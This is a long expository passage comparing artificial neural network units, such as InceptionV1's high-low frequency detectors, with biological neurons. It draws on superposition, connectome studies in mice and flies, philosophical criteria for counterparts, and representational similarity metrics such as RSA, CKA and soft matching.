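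A distributed feature is also harder to find in a small sample. Suppose neurons like *a* and neurons like *b* each make up 1% of IT. A random sample of 168 neurons has a 66% chance of including both kinds. If dedicated *x* neurons made up 1% of IT, the same sample would have an 82% chance of including at least one.

Researchers need to limit which combinations of neurons count, or the claim that the brain represents a feature becomes trivial. The light receptors in the eye carry all the visual information the brain gets about whether a picture shows a face, but extracting it takes many stages of nonlinear processing. Researchers commonly allow only weighted sums, because a single neuron further along could compute one from its inputs. A neuron that added *a* and *b* with equal weights would respond just as unit *x* does. But the brain doesn't need to contain such a neuron, since later stages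 could use *a* and *b* directly.

### More features than neurons

Sometimes the network mixes features. One polysemantic unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and it may have no matching neuron even in a brain with separate neurons for all three. Mixing lowers the unit's correlation with any one feature, just as it does for a recording channel that combines several neurons. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate that a unit giving equal weight to three independent features has a correlation of 0.58 with each.

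The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Two neurons can hold three features if the features rarely appear together:

*n*₁ = *x* − *y*/2 − *z*/2

*n*₂ = (√3/2)(*y* − *z*)

Each feature moves the pair of responses in its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. When only one feature is present, you can tell which one it is from the direction and how strong it is from the distance. A weighted sum of the responses can't recover the features this well. If the three features are independent and equally variable, the best weighted sum accounts for only two thirds of the variance in each. So with superposition, a brain area could carry a feature that even a linear prediction from all its neurons would partly miss.

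Neuroscientists say that a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to several different things. The best-known examples come from the frontal lobes of macaques, where many neurons respond to several aspects of a task at once and change their tuning with the context. Mixed selectivity does not prove superposition, because neurons *a* and *b* above are also mixed even though there are only as many features as neurons. Longon and colleagues consider it uncertain whether brains use superposition at all.

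Longon and colleagues used artificial networks to test how much superposition hides shared features. They trained pairs of small networks to compress and reconstruct 64 artificial features, each present 10% of the time, using only 8, 16 or 32 units. The networks in a pair differed only in their random starting weights, yet they distributed their shared features across units differently. Nearly every unit's mix of those features had a correlation below 0.5 with that of the most similar unit in the other network.

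The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. This is a second network that represents a layer's activity with a larger set of variables, only a few of which are active at once. The aim is for each variable to represent one feature. With 16 or 32 units, the variables from the two networks matched one to one much better than the original units had. With 8 units they matched worse, possibly because the two networks had learned few of the same features.

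The results for full-sized image classifiers were less consistent. Separating the features improved matching between two copies of ResNet50 in a deep layer but reduced it in an intermediate one. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, separation improved matching in both layers tested. Longon and colleagues suggest that simple features in intermediate layers may already have their own units, in which case the autoencoder's errors outweigh the benefit of separating them. High-low frequency detectors also occur at fairly early to intermediate depths, so superposition isn't an obvious explanation if one of them lacks a matching neuron.

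Longon and colleagues compared the networks with fMRI scans of four people who had each viewed 10,000 photographs. In the first person they report, replacing a network's units with the separated variables improved linear predictions of responses in higher visual areas by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. The other three showed similar patterns. This suggests that superposition in the networks had hidden some of their similarity to the brain, although the autoencoder could also have constructed useful new features. There was too little brain data to separate the brain's features too, and fMRI can't show whether any single neuron matches.

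Superposition can also lower the scores of methods that compare whole populations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) calculates these scores for two systems that have the same *n* features but pack them at random into *m* neurons each. If *m* is much smaller than *n*, two of the standard scores are about *m*/*n*, so two systems with the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons each would score about 0.1. In the paper's simulations, a pair of systems that shared only some features could score higher than a pair that shared all of them but packed them more tightly.

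The calculation assumes that the two systems pack their features independently of each other. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that tuning in V1 and in face areas is very similar across individuals and species, which suggests that some prominent features reliably have their own neurons.

### Do single neurons line up with single units?

An early test compared units with neurons one to one. Arend, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Single units in a deep neural network functionally correspond with neurons*, used recordings from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT of macaques that had viewed 2,560 greyscale pictures of objects. For each site, they searched each of 14 networks for the unit with the most similar responses. They counted each channel at each image position as a separate unit, so every network had a very large number of candidates. In the network that scored best overall, the median correlation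 between a site and its best-matching unit was 0.62 for V4 and 0.43 for IT.

A search over so many candidates will find some similarity by chance, but not this much. With 2,560 independent images, the best of a million unrelated units would reach a correlation of only about 0.1. Arend and colleagues chose and scored the pairs on the same images, but a check on one network suggested that they had enough images for the scores to generalize to new ones. They also warn that each site may have combined signals from up to three neurons.

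These correlations don't show that cortex and the networks use the same axes. In the two-feature example, a code turned by 45 degrees still gives a correlation of 0.71, which is higher than either median. The search also started from the neurons and looked for a unit to match each one, so the result could have been the same even if most units had no matching neuron.

In 2021 Irina Higgins and colleagues reported a closer correspondence for faces. They compared 159 neurons in a face area of macaque IT with a network that compresses pictures of faces into a small number of variables. Its training encourages each variable to stand for a separate property, such as age or gender. Single neurons matched single variables better than they matched the units of several other models, including networks trained to classify images. This is evidence that some face cells respond along meaningful axes, but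 the network was designed to have such axes.

A more direct test is to rotate one of the two systems, as De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. For each neuron or unit in one system, the researchers find the most similar unit in the other and measure the correlation on new stimuli. They then repeat the matching after randomly rotating the other system's responses, which mixes the units but preserves every distance between stimuli. Rotation should worsen the match if the two systems share some axes, and make no difference on average if the original axes are arbitrary.

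The test comes from Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, a conference presentation of work that first appeared in 2024 and was published in a journal in 2026. De Varda and colleagues report that, in this test, the original axes of vision and hearing networks, and of sensory cortex, matched across systems more closely than randomly rotated ones.

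De Varda and colleagues applied the same test to 12 language models and found a small but consistent effect. Rotation lowered the average correlation between models from 0.27 to 0.25, with a drop in every pair. Between the models and fMRI scans of people reading sentences, it lowered the average from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. A rotation chosen to maximize the match did better than the original axes, so the researchers call the original axes "partially canonical". The numbers for vision may be different. But in any domain, a drop in the average shows only that the systems share some axes, not which units have counterparts.

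The language results also suggest using a retrained copy of the same network as a baseline. Two copies of the same small model, trained from different random starting points, had an average correlation of only 0.30. A unit with no match in a brain may also have none in a retrained copy of its own network, in which case the missing brain match is weak evidence that networks and brains differ. High-low frequency detectors do fairly well by this standard, since similar units appeared in four networks.

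Researchers disagree about why some axes would be special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) distinguishes layers where any direction is as good as any other from layers with a privileged basis, where features are pushed to line up with single units, though they often don't. This push may come from the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its summed input. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considers a two-layer network without this function, where the later layer's weights can undo any rotation of the earlier layer, so no axes are special. A rectifier prevents this because rotating the responses before rectifying them gives a different result from rotating them afterwards.

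*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* describes an experiment to test this explanation by training networks to match or avoid another network's axes. However, Robinson (2025) reports that specialized units resembling brain responses can emerge even in layers whose outputs don't pass through a nonlinear function. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proposes the more general explanation that the constraints of the task produce the axes. If so, a brain and a network that face the same hard task should often develop similar single-unit tuning, and a missing match would be more surprising than if the code were arbitrary.

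### Neurons that signal in two directions

Neuron *b* in the two-feature example fires more when *x* is present and less when *y* is present. A real neuron can do this only if it has a baseline firing rate, because its rate can't fall below zero.

Many neurons in macaque visual cortex seem to work this way. For *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (eLife, revised version June 2026), Nikos Karantzas, Katrin Franke and colleagues recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, from two animals for each area. They trained digital twins (models of the neurons' responses) and kept the 443 V1 and 205 V4 neurons that the twins predicted well. They then used the twins to predict each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs.

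Some neurons were predicted to respond strongly to a few photographs and hardly at all to the rest. Others had predicted responses spread more evenly above and below their firing rate when the animal viewed a grey screen. The researchers measured this difference by the skewness of the predicted responses, which is high for a neuron that is nearly silent most of the time. They classed neurons with a skewness below 2 as "non-sparse", which included 315 of the V1 neurons and 168 of the V4 neurons. Skewness varies continuously across neurons, so the cutoff is a convenience.

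For most non-sparse neurons, the photographs predicted to evoke the weakest responses resembled one another as much as those predicted to evoke the strongest. In V1, the suppressing images differed from the exciting ones in orientation, spatial frequency or texture. In V4, they often showed different contours or combinations of colours. The researchers saw no consistent relationship between a neuron's exciting and suppressing features, but a feature that excited one neuron often suppressed another, as *y* does with neurons *a* and *b*.

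A photograph's similarity to the most and least activating images alone explained 23% of the variance in the twin's predictions for non-sparse V4 neurons, compared with 4% for similarity to random images. Replacing either set with random images made the predictions worse, so both features contributed. But most of the variance remained unexplained, so the two features are far from a complete description of these neurons.

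The evidence from living neurons is more limited. In non-sparse neurons, the test photograph that the twin ranked lowest, out of 75 for V1 and 150 for V4, usually evoked a recorded response below baseline. But the researchers did not show the animals the least activating images from their much larger search. The V4 twins also used features from ResNet50, which might have influenced the result, although their predictions of which images were extreme broadly matched those of a different kind of model trained only on the recordings. The researchers found a similar pattern in recordings from V1 and two neighbouring areas in eight mice.

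A standard rectified unit has no equivalent of firing below baseline, because its lowest output is zero. The table compares two such units with a neuron that fires 10 times a second at baseline. The neuron's rates are invented for illustration.

| Image | Unit for *x* | Rectified unit for *x* − *y* | Neuron excited by *x* and suppressed by *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| *x* alone | 1 | 1 | 18 |
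| *y* alone | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *x* and *y* together | 1 | 0 | 10 |

An image of *x* alone evokes the highest response in all three columns, so someone who compared only the most exciting images could take the neuron as a counterpart of either unit. Showing *x* and *y* together would distinguish the neuron from the unit for *x*. The experimenter would need to compare *y* alone with plain grey to distinguish it from the rectified unit for *x* − *y*. Feature visualizations, top photographs and MEIs all leave out such images.

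Rectification can also hide a similarity. A network could carry everything the neuron signals with two units, one for *x* − *y* and one for *y* − *x*. If the neuron's responses were normally distributed around baseline, its correlation with the matching unit would be only 0.86, even though both compute the same difference. A search with a correlation threshold of 0.9 would reject the pair.

Training can raise a unit's baseline by giving it a positive bias, a constant added to its sum before the rectifier. Researchers can also read the sum, which can go below zero, and search for images that make it as low as possible. They can't do the same for a nearly silent neuron from its firing alone. For the sparse neurons in the macaque study, the twins were poor at predicting which photographs would evoke the weakest responses, because most photographs left the neurons close to their baseline.

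An obvious candidate for an image that suppresses a high-low frequency detector is its preferred pattern with the two sides swapped. The units respond much less to the swapped pattern, but an output near zero could mean either that the pattern fails to excite the unit or that it drives the unit's summed input far below zero. In mice, a neuron with a raised baseline firing rate could show the difference directly. Electrode recordings would be preferable for this, because calcium imaging is poor at detecting a drop from an already low firing rate.

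## Does a counterpart have to play the same role in a circuit?

If a counterpart must play the same role in a circuit, a mouse neuron that responds exactly like one of InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors is not a counterpart if its inputs and outputs differ from the detector's. A neuron with matching inputs and outputs might be a counterpart even if its tuning is somewhat different.

Checking whether an artificial neuron and a biological one play the same role in a circuit requires knowing the wiring of both the network and the brain. The network's wiring is its weights, which researchers can read directly. In brains, researchers have only recently managed to record the activity of thousands of neurons and then map the connections between them.

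### How InceptionV1 builds and uses its detectors

A unit could come to prefer fine detail on one side in two ways. Its inputs might already distinguish the two sides, or they might respond to fine or coarse texture anywhere, with the unit's weights determining which texture it prefers on each side. Schubert and colleagues examined the weights from the layer below to find out which. For one detector, most of the strong weights came from two groups of inputs. One group excites the detector on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The same two groups feed the rest of the family, with the arrangement rotated to a different angle for each detector.

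The researchers checked these groups with a version of non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers by a few simple patterns. For one detector, it approximates the weight from input unit *c* at position *p* as:

*w*(*p*, *c*) ≈ *s*₁(*p*) *g*₁(*c*) + *s*₂(*p*) *g*₂(*c*)

Here *g*₁(*c*) is how strongly input unit *c* belongs to the first group, and *s*₁(*p*) is that group's effect at position *p*. The second term does the same for the second group. All the detectors share the two groups, but each has its own maps, *s*₁ and *s*₂. Group membership can't be negative, but a map can be positive at some positions and negative at others.

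The method returns as many groups as the user requests, so getting two is not evidence that there are two. A separate test with striped patterns is better evidence, because one group preferred fine texture and the other coarse. A narrow stage between the two layers in InceptionV1 pushes the weights towards this form, which may be partly why the groups were so distinct. But Schubert and colleagues found similar groups in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and report that the result does not depend on such a stage.

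In each network, the two maps are close to mirror images. Wherever fine texture excites the detector, coarse texture inhibits it. If the symmetry were exact, and ignoring any constant the unit adds, its response would be:

*r* = max(0, Σₚ *s*(*p*) [*H*(*p*) − *L*(*p*)])

*H*(*p*) and *L*(*p*) are the activity of the fine and coarse groups at position *p*, and *s*(*p*) is positive on the side where the detector prefers fine detail and negative on the other. A uniform texture adds about as much on one side as it subtracts on the other, so the detector barely responds. Swapping the two sides of the preferred pattern reverses the sign of the sum, so the swapped pattern probably drives the sum well below zero.

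To find out which units use the detectors, the researchers ranked the units in the next layer by the combined strength of their weights from the whole family (the square root of the sum of the squares). Eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries. One of these also receives signals about ordinary edges, colour contrast and the ends of lines, so a change in frequency is only one of its cues. Other units in that layer use the detectors to help detect curves, bumps or textures. Some object detectors give them negative weights, so that a change in frequency counts against the object in places where it should be continuous.

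Judging by the weights, boundary detection is therefore the detectors' main role, but not their only one. A large weight also doesn't show how much a unit depends on an input, because that varies with how often the input is active. Removing the detectors and measuring the effect on the boundary units would be a more direct test, but Schubert and colleagues don't report one.

### What the wiring of one mouse shows

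The closest biological equivalent to these weights is the wiring of the MICrONS mouse, which has both recorded responses and mapped connections. Ding and colleagues could use only a small part of this wiring. They needed excitatory neurons in the upper layers of V1 with a reconstruction matched to the recording, reliable responses and an accurate digital twin. That left 19 neurons whose outputs they could trace to 570 others, for a total of 706 connected pairs.

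Pairs of connected neurons had slightly more similar preferences than 18,162 control pairs, in which one neuron's axon ran close to the other's dendrites (its input branches) but formed no synapse. The average similarity of their most exciting inputs was 0.06 for connected pairs and 0.03 for control pairs, on a scale where 1 means identical.

The receiving neurons were also more invariant than the neurons that sent them signals. The diversity index, the earlier measure of invariance, rose by an average of 0.16 from sender to receiver. It rose by 0.14 in the control pairs, a difference that was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04). Most of the rise therefore occurred because the 19 senders were less invariant than the neurons around them, not because of which neurons were connected.

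The remaining 0.02 doesn't seem to come from senders connecting to especially invariant partners either, since the partners were on average no more invariant than the control neurons. It more likely arises because the less invariant senders formed more synapses per millimetre of axon running alongside other neurons' dendrites (a rank correlation of −0.49 across the 19). Those senders would then contribute more of the connected pairs and increase the average rise.

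Ding and colleagues take their results as evidence for a hierarchy, in line with Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that complex cells become tolerant by combining signals from simple cells. This evidence is modest and concerns the average, so it does not show how any one bipartite neuron works. The analysis includes 706 pairs and 570 receiving neurons, an average of 1.2 inputs per receiver, while a cortical neuron has thousands of synapses. To show that a bipartite neuron is built like a high-low frequency detector, researchers would need to find many of its inputs and check that those for fine texture come from one part of the receptive field and those for coarse patterns from the other. Ding and colleagues leave for future work how several inputs jointly shape a bipartite neuron, as the reconstruction becomes more complete.

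In InceptionV1, each group of inputs excites a detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, so inhibition matters about as much as excitation. A cortical version of this circuit would need inhibitory neurons, but the 706 pairs analyzed include only excitatory ones. The pairs also don't show what later stages do with a bipartite neuron's signals, so nobody yet knows whether the mouse uses them to find boundaries.

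### A visual system with a complete parts list

The fruit fly's visual system is small enough to catalogue almost completely. In *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, Nern, Loesche and colleagues (2025) mapped one male fly's right optic lobe, which processes signals from the right eye. They cut the nervous system into 66 slabs and imaged them for about a year on seven electron microscopes. They then sorted about 53,000 neurons by shape and connections into 732 types, about half of which needed new names.

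Fifteen of the types appear once in nearly every column of the lobe, and each column corresponds to one lens of the eye. Each of these types resembles a convolutional channel because the same kind of cell repeats across the visual field. The wiring also distinguishes nearly all the types, since more than 99% of them have a unique combination of five strongest connections.

A claim that no neuron in this lobe has a certain place in the circuit is nearly provable. A search of the database could settle, for example, whether any cell there combines signals from two particular types and passes them to a third, without the sampling problems that affect recordings. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system*, another catalogue of the fly's optic lobe, lists "complete and unbiased sampling" among the advantages of working from a wiring map. The known gaps are small. The lobe's outermost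 region is incomplete, and Nern and colleagues estimate that their count is missing 2,777 cells there and 459 light receptors. But the result would apply only to one side of one male fly.

A claim about tuning is harder to prove, because a wiring map doesn't show how neurons respond. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tested how well wiring can be used to predict those responses. They built a network of 45,669 simulated neurons of 64 types, connected as in earlier maps of the fly's motion pathways. The wiring left only 734 numbers to be learned, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. They trained the network to estimate motion in videos, without recordings from flies, and then compared its neurons' responses with measurements from 26 studies.

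Across the ten best models, the typical prediction was right for all 32 types known to prefer either light or dark. The models also correctly predicted that the neurons called T4 and T5 are selective for the direction of motion. The predictions depended on both the wiring and the task. With the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the models still predicted preferences for light or dark accurately but predicted direction selectivity poorly.

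However, the same wiring and task did not always produce the same tuning. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models and grouped them by how their T4c neurons responded. In real flies, these neurons prefer upward motion. The same was true in one group of models, but in a second group they preferred downward motion, and in a third they had no preferred direction. The average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the models with the wrong direction did almost as well as those with the right one. The first two groups differed in whether two of T4c's inputs preferred light or dark. Researchers could identify the right group by recording from T4c or those inputs, but not from the wiring alone.

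How much the wiring determines units' responses depends partly on how dense it is. The researchers built artificial networks for recognising handwritten digits, then trained copies with the same wiring on the same task. When each unit had 10% of the possible connections, the responses of matching units in the original and the copy had a median correlation of 0.85. With 80%, it was 0.38. When the researchers also gave the copies rough connection strengths, the median correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

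Wiring can sometimes rule out a kind of tuning. A neuron can't detect the direction of motion from a single point of the image, so unless its inputs are already direction-selective, it needs signals from several columns, arranged asymmetrically. Lappalainen and colleagues estimated that 19 of their 64 types receive such signals, but their models predicted direction selectivity in only 12. The absence of the necessary wiring is therefore better evidence about tuning than its presence. A high-low frequency detector would need inputs from at least two parts of the visual field, but many neurons have those, so this test would exclude few candidates.

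Other things that affect a neuron's responses are missing from the map or the models. Nern and colleagues had no reliable way to detect modulation by neuropeptides, small molecules that change how neurons behave, and they inferred most neurons' main chemical signals from the appearance of their synapses. The models of Lappalainen and colleagues leave out direct electrical connections between neurons. It is also unclear how widely signals spread. According to *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, earlier analyses found short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, which could mean that signals spread widely. Its own model of the same kind of data suggests that activity stays within small, independent groups of neurons, and the paper calls for experiments that disturb the neurons directly.

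A wiring map can still lead researchers to cells they would not otherwise have looked for. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the connections of six types of fly neuron to predict, for experiments to test, that they signal the orientation of what the fly sees. The review *Connectomes* describes the neuron type LT52, which researchers first identified in a wiring map and then recorded in living flies. LT52 belongs to the visual system, yet it responded more strongly to signals about the fly's own movements than to visual stimuli. The researchers concluded that it stops a fly from steering towards its own leg while grooming. A network trained on photographs has no body to steer and receives no movement signals, so none of its units could play this role, even if one matched LT52's visual responses exactly.

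### How much of the circuit has to match?

Biologists call body parts homologous if they derive from the same part in a common ancestor, as a bird's wing and a human arm do. Parts that do the same job but evolved separately, such as a bird's wing and a fly's wing, are called analogous. Nern and colleagues note that the regions of the fly's optic lobe have homologues across insects and crustaceans. Two neurons in different species could therefore be counterparts by origin even if their tuning had diverged.

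No artificial unit is homologous to a neuron. Ideas from neuroscience influenced the design of convolutional networks, but InceptionV1 learned its detectors from photographs and didn't inherit them from an animal. If "counterpart" meant "homologue", every unit would lack one, so it would be uninformative to say that a particular unit does.

Requiring every connection to match leads to the same result. In InceptionV1, a unit for fine texture excites some high-low frequency detectors and inhibits others, depending on their positions and preferred directions. A cortical neuron generally excites all its targets or inhibits them all, so it couldn't have the same outputs. Two neurons of the same type in one fly would often fail to match too, because they may connect to different individual cells, as Nern and colleagues point out.

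The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a less extreme standard in 2011. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, they argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism that produces it. Their standard is for explanations, but it suggests a similar one for counterparts. A neuron would be a unit's counterpart if such a mapping matched the two and also matched their inputs and outputs.

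Some philosophers think the demand excludes good explanations. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, defends "minimal models", which explain why different systems behave alike by showing that their differences don't matter. Chirimuuta's *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) argues that work in computational neuroscience creates similar difficulties for Kaplan and Craver. Two circuits that compute the difference between fine and coarse texture by different means might fall under the same minimal model, but a strict mapping would distinguish them.

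Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins tried to build abstraction into the mapping itself. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) explains that their standard, called 3M++, lets a model omit details if it keeps the causally relevant features needed to produce the phenomenon. Their example of a model that meets this standard is a convolutional network used to model the primate ventral stream. By this standard, a model might be able to leave out an inhibitory neuron between the fine-texture cells and a bipartite neuron. It probably could not leave out the opposition between fine and coarse inputs, since the network's response depends on that opposition.

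It is hard to establish which features are causally relevant and where in the brain they belong. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, Grujičić and Illari compare two studies that tried to do this by intervening. Bashivan and colleagues (2019) used a network to synthesize images that drove chosen sites in macaque V4 as intended. They matched V4 to a stage of the network in the usual order, in which early visual areas correspond to early layers and late areas to late layers. Sexton and Love (2022) replaced the activity of a network layer with activity derived from brain recordings and checked whether the network could still recognise objects. They found that activity from every visual area they tested, even the earliest, worked best in place of a late layer's activity. Grujičić and Illari conclude that the two studies improved prediction and control but didn't establish a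 shared mechanism, because they assign the same operations to different parts of the brain. If researchers can't yet agree on which layer corresponds to V4, the role of a single unit in that layer is even less certain.

In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle emphasise the difference between information that an experimenter can extract from neural activity and information that the brain uses. For example, the activity of face-selective neurons can reveal whether someone is looking at a house or a chair, but this doesn't show that the brain relies on those neurons to recognise houses and chairs.

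Prince and colleagues compared two models that predict the average response of one person's face region from the same layer of AlexNet. One model could give any unit a positive or negative weight, while the other could use only positive weights on a small number of units. Both predicted the responses to 1,000 new photographs about equally well. The researchers then removed from AlexNet the 1% of the layer's units that each model weighted most heavily, and measured how much worse the network became at recognising each of 1,000 categories. The two patterns of damage had a correlation of only 0.149. The second model's units mattered more for categories whose pictures often include faces, such as trombones. So two models can predict a brain region about equally well even though the units they weight most heavily play different roles in the network. The experiment lesioned only the network, so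 it can't show which model is right about the brain.

The table applies several standards of sameness to the high-low frequency detectors.

| What has to match | Do bipartite mouse neurons match? | What a claim of "no counterpart" would require |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary origin | No | No evidence, since it is true of every unit |
| Every connection and its sign | No | Hardly any evidence, since even neurons of one type would often fail |
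| Fine and coarse inputs that oppose each other on two sides | Unknown | The main inputs of every candidate neuron |
| Use in finding boundaries | Unknown | The effect of disturbing every candidate |
| Any contribution to seeing where objects end | Almost certainly some do | Evidence that the animal can't see where objects end |

Under the first two standards, a unit trivially has no counterpart. The last standard makes it almost impossible for a unit to lack one, because an animal that can separate objects from their background must have some neurons that contribute to doing so. Ding and colleagues cite behavioural studies in which mice did this using texture alone. Only the two standards in between could separate units that have counterparts from units that don't.

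The opposition between fine and coarse inputs is the more practical of these two to test. It is loose enough to include the detectors in different networks, whose individual weights differ, but strict enough to exclude a neuron that responds only to brightness edges. A more complete reconstruction of the MICrONS mouse could identify a neuron's inputs, and the mouse's digital twin could estimate what each input prefers.

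Testing whether a mouse uses its bipartite neurons to find boundaries between textures would be harder. The obvious experiment is to silence them during the task, but they seem to be so common that this would shut down most of V1. The mouse would then probably fail at many visual tasks, whether or not it normally uses these neurons to find boundaries.

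## Which comparison metrics can detect a missing counterpart?

Few brains have wiring diagrams, so researchers usually compare networks and brains by their responses to the same images. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) gathers about 100 metrics for such comparisons in a software library. Most of the popular ones compare a whole layer with a whole brain area and give a single score. That score can be high even if some of the layer's units have no counterpart.

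Let *X* be a table with one row per image and one column per network unit, and let *Y* be the same kind of table for recorded neurons. Column *x*ᵢ holds the responses of unit *i*, and column *y*ⱼ holds those of neuron *j*. If each column has mean 0 and its squared entries sum to 1, the dot product *x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ is the correlation between the responses of unit *i* and neuron *j*.

### Pairing units with neurons

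The most direct metric is a unit's correlation with whichever neuron resembles it most:

best(*i*) = maxⱼ (*x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ)

Matching each artificial unit to its most similar single neuron gives each unit its own score, which a search for that unit's counterpart requires. But this metric ignores combinations of neurons, so it misses a feature that the brain spreads across several of them. The score also tends to rise with the number of recorded neurons, because a larger sample offers more chances of a good match.

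Averaging these scores over all the units can mislead. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) shows this with three systems. Two have three neurons each, and the third has six, which between them match all the neurons in the other two. Each of the smaller systems therefore matches the larger one perfectly, although the two smaller systems have nothing in common.

One-to-one assignment uses each neuron only once. It looks for the pairing π of *N* units with *N* neurons that gives the highest average correlation:

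max over π of (1/*N*) Σᵢ *x*ᵢ · *y*_π(*i*)

When one-to-one matching maximizes the total correlation, a unit's partner depends on the other units. Suppose that neuron 1 has a correlation of 0.90 with unit A and 0.85 with unit B, while neuron 2 has a correlation of 0.30 with A and 0.20 with B. Pairing A with neuron 2 and B with neuron 1 gives a total of 1.15, compared with 1.10 for the opposite pairing. Unit A therefore gets a poor partner even though neuron 1 matches it well.

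This method also needs equal numbers of units and neurons, which real recordings almost never provide. Khosla and Williams therefore developed soft matching, which can divide a unit among several neurons:

max over *P* of Σᵢⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ (*x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ)

*P*ᵢⱼ is the share of the matching that links unit *i* to neuron *j*. With *N*ₓ units and *N*ᵧ neurons, each unit's shares must add up to 1/*N*ₓ and each neuron's to 1/*N*ᵧ, so every unit and every neuron must be matched. In the three-system example, soft matching gives each small system a more sensible score of 0.5 with the large one.

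Soft matching is a poor test for a single counterpart because it must match every neuron to some unit. With 10 units and 100 neurons, each unit has to cover the equivalent of ten neurons. A unit that matches one neuron perfectly and is uncorrelated with the rest therefore has an average match of only 0.1. Soft matching measures whether two populations contain similar tuning in similar proportions, so a rare but perfect counterpart adds little to the score.

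### Building a unit from many neurons

Linear regression predicts a unit's responses from a weighted sum of all the neurons. The usual version, ridge regression, chooses the weights *w* that minimize:

‖*x*ᵢ − *Yw*‖² + λ‖*w*‖²

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalizes large weights. Without the penalty, and with at least as many neurons as images, regression can usually reproduce any set of responses exactly, even random numbers. Researchers therefore score the prediction on images they did not use to choose the weights.

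A perfect score on new images shows that a weighted sum of the neurons carries the feature, but not that any single neuron resembles the unit. In the rotated code described earlier, 100 neurons together predict a unit exactly, although the best single neuron typically has a correlation of only about 0.28 with it.

Regression can be more informative when it fails to predict the unit than when it succeeds. If one neuron matched the unit, regression could put all its weight on that neuron, so *Measuring the Measures* (2025) describes linear prediction as an upper bound on similarity. With noisy neurons and few images, however, regression may not find the right weights and can do worse on new images than the best single neuron. Researchers could repeat the regression with different limits on how many neurons it may use. If one neuron predicts the unit nearly as well as a hundred, the unit probably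 has a single counterpart. If accuracy climbs slowly as the limit rises, the feature is more likely to be distributed across neurons.

### Metrics that ignore rotation

Three other common metrics compare the overall arrangement of the images in each system's responses. Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting one set of responses to fit the other as closely as possible:

*d* = min over *Q* of ‖*X* − *YQ*‖

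Researchers first scale both tables to the same overall size. *Q* can then be any rotation or reflection. If *Q* could only reorder the neurons, it would match them one to one.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts with every pair of images. For images *a* and *b*, it measures how different the two patterns of activity are across all the units:

*D*ₐᵦ = 1 − corr(pattern for *a*, pattern for *b*)

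It does the same for the neurons, and the score is the correlation between the two sets of differences. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a related measure:

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Rotating either system's responses leaves CKA and Procrustes distance unchanged. RSA also stays unchanged if researchers measure the differences between responses as distances, and usually changes little if they use correlations.

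These metrics can't show whether a particular unit has a counterpart. Suppose researchers calculate CKA between one unit and 100 uncorrelated neurons. The numerator is the sum of the unit's squared correlations with the neurons, and the denominator is √100, or 10. If one neuron matches the unit perfectly and the others are uncorrelated with it, CKA is 1/10. If the neurons instead carry the same feature in a rotated code, the squared correlations still add up to 1, so CKA is still 1/10, even though no neuron closely matches the unit.

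Khosla and Williams give a visual example using the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer. Many of these filters are recognisable edge detectors, but hardly any are after a random rotation. Procrustes distance and CKA still treat the two sets as equivalent.

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, pushing the units in some of them to specialise in one digit each. All the networks were about 98.5% accurate. When compared with an ordinary network, other ordinary networks had an average RSA score of 0.958 and the specialised networks had 0.961. The average CKA score was 0.976 for both. Both metrics were therefore almost unaffected by a change in tuning that would matter a great deal to someone looking for a digit detector.

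Bertram and colleagues also found that in recordings from the mouse retina and V1, a random 5% of neurons scored close to the maximum on RSA and CKA when compared with the full population. A rare type of neuron could therefore be missing from one system without changing the score much.

The table shows the result that each metric tends to give for a unit in three situations, assuming little noise and enough images.

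| Metric | One neuron matches | Feature spread over many neurons | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single neuron | Match | No match | No match |
| One-to-one assignment | Match, unless another unit takes the neuron | No match | No match |
| Soft matching | Often a weak match | No match | No match |
| Linear regression | Good prediction | Good prediction | Poor prediction |
| RSA, CKA, Procrustes | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

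No single metric distinguishes all three situations, but two together can. If the best match is poor but linear prediction is good, this suggests a different code. Poor results on both would be expected if the feature were absent.

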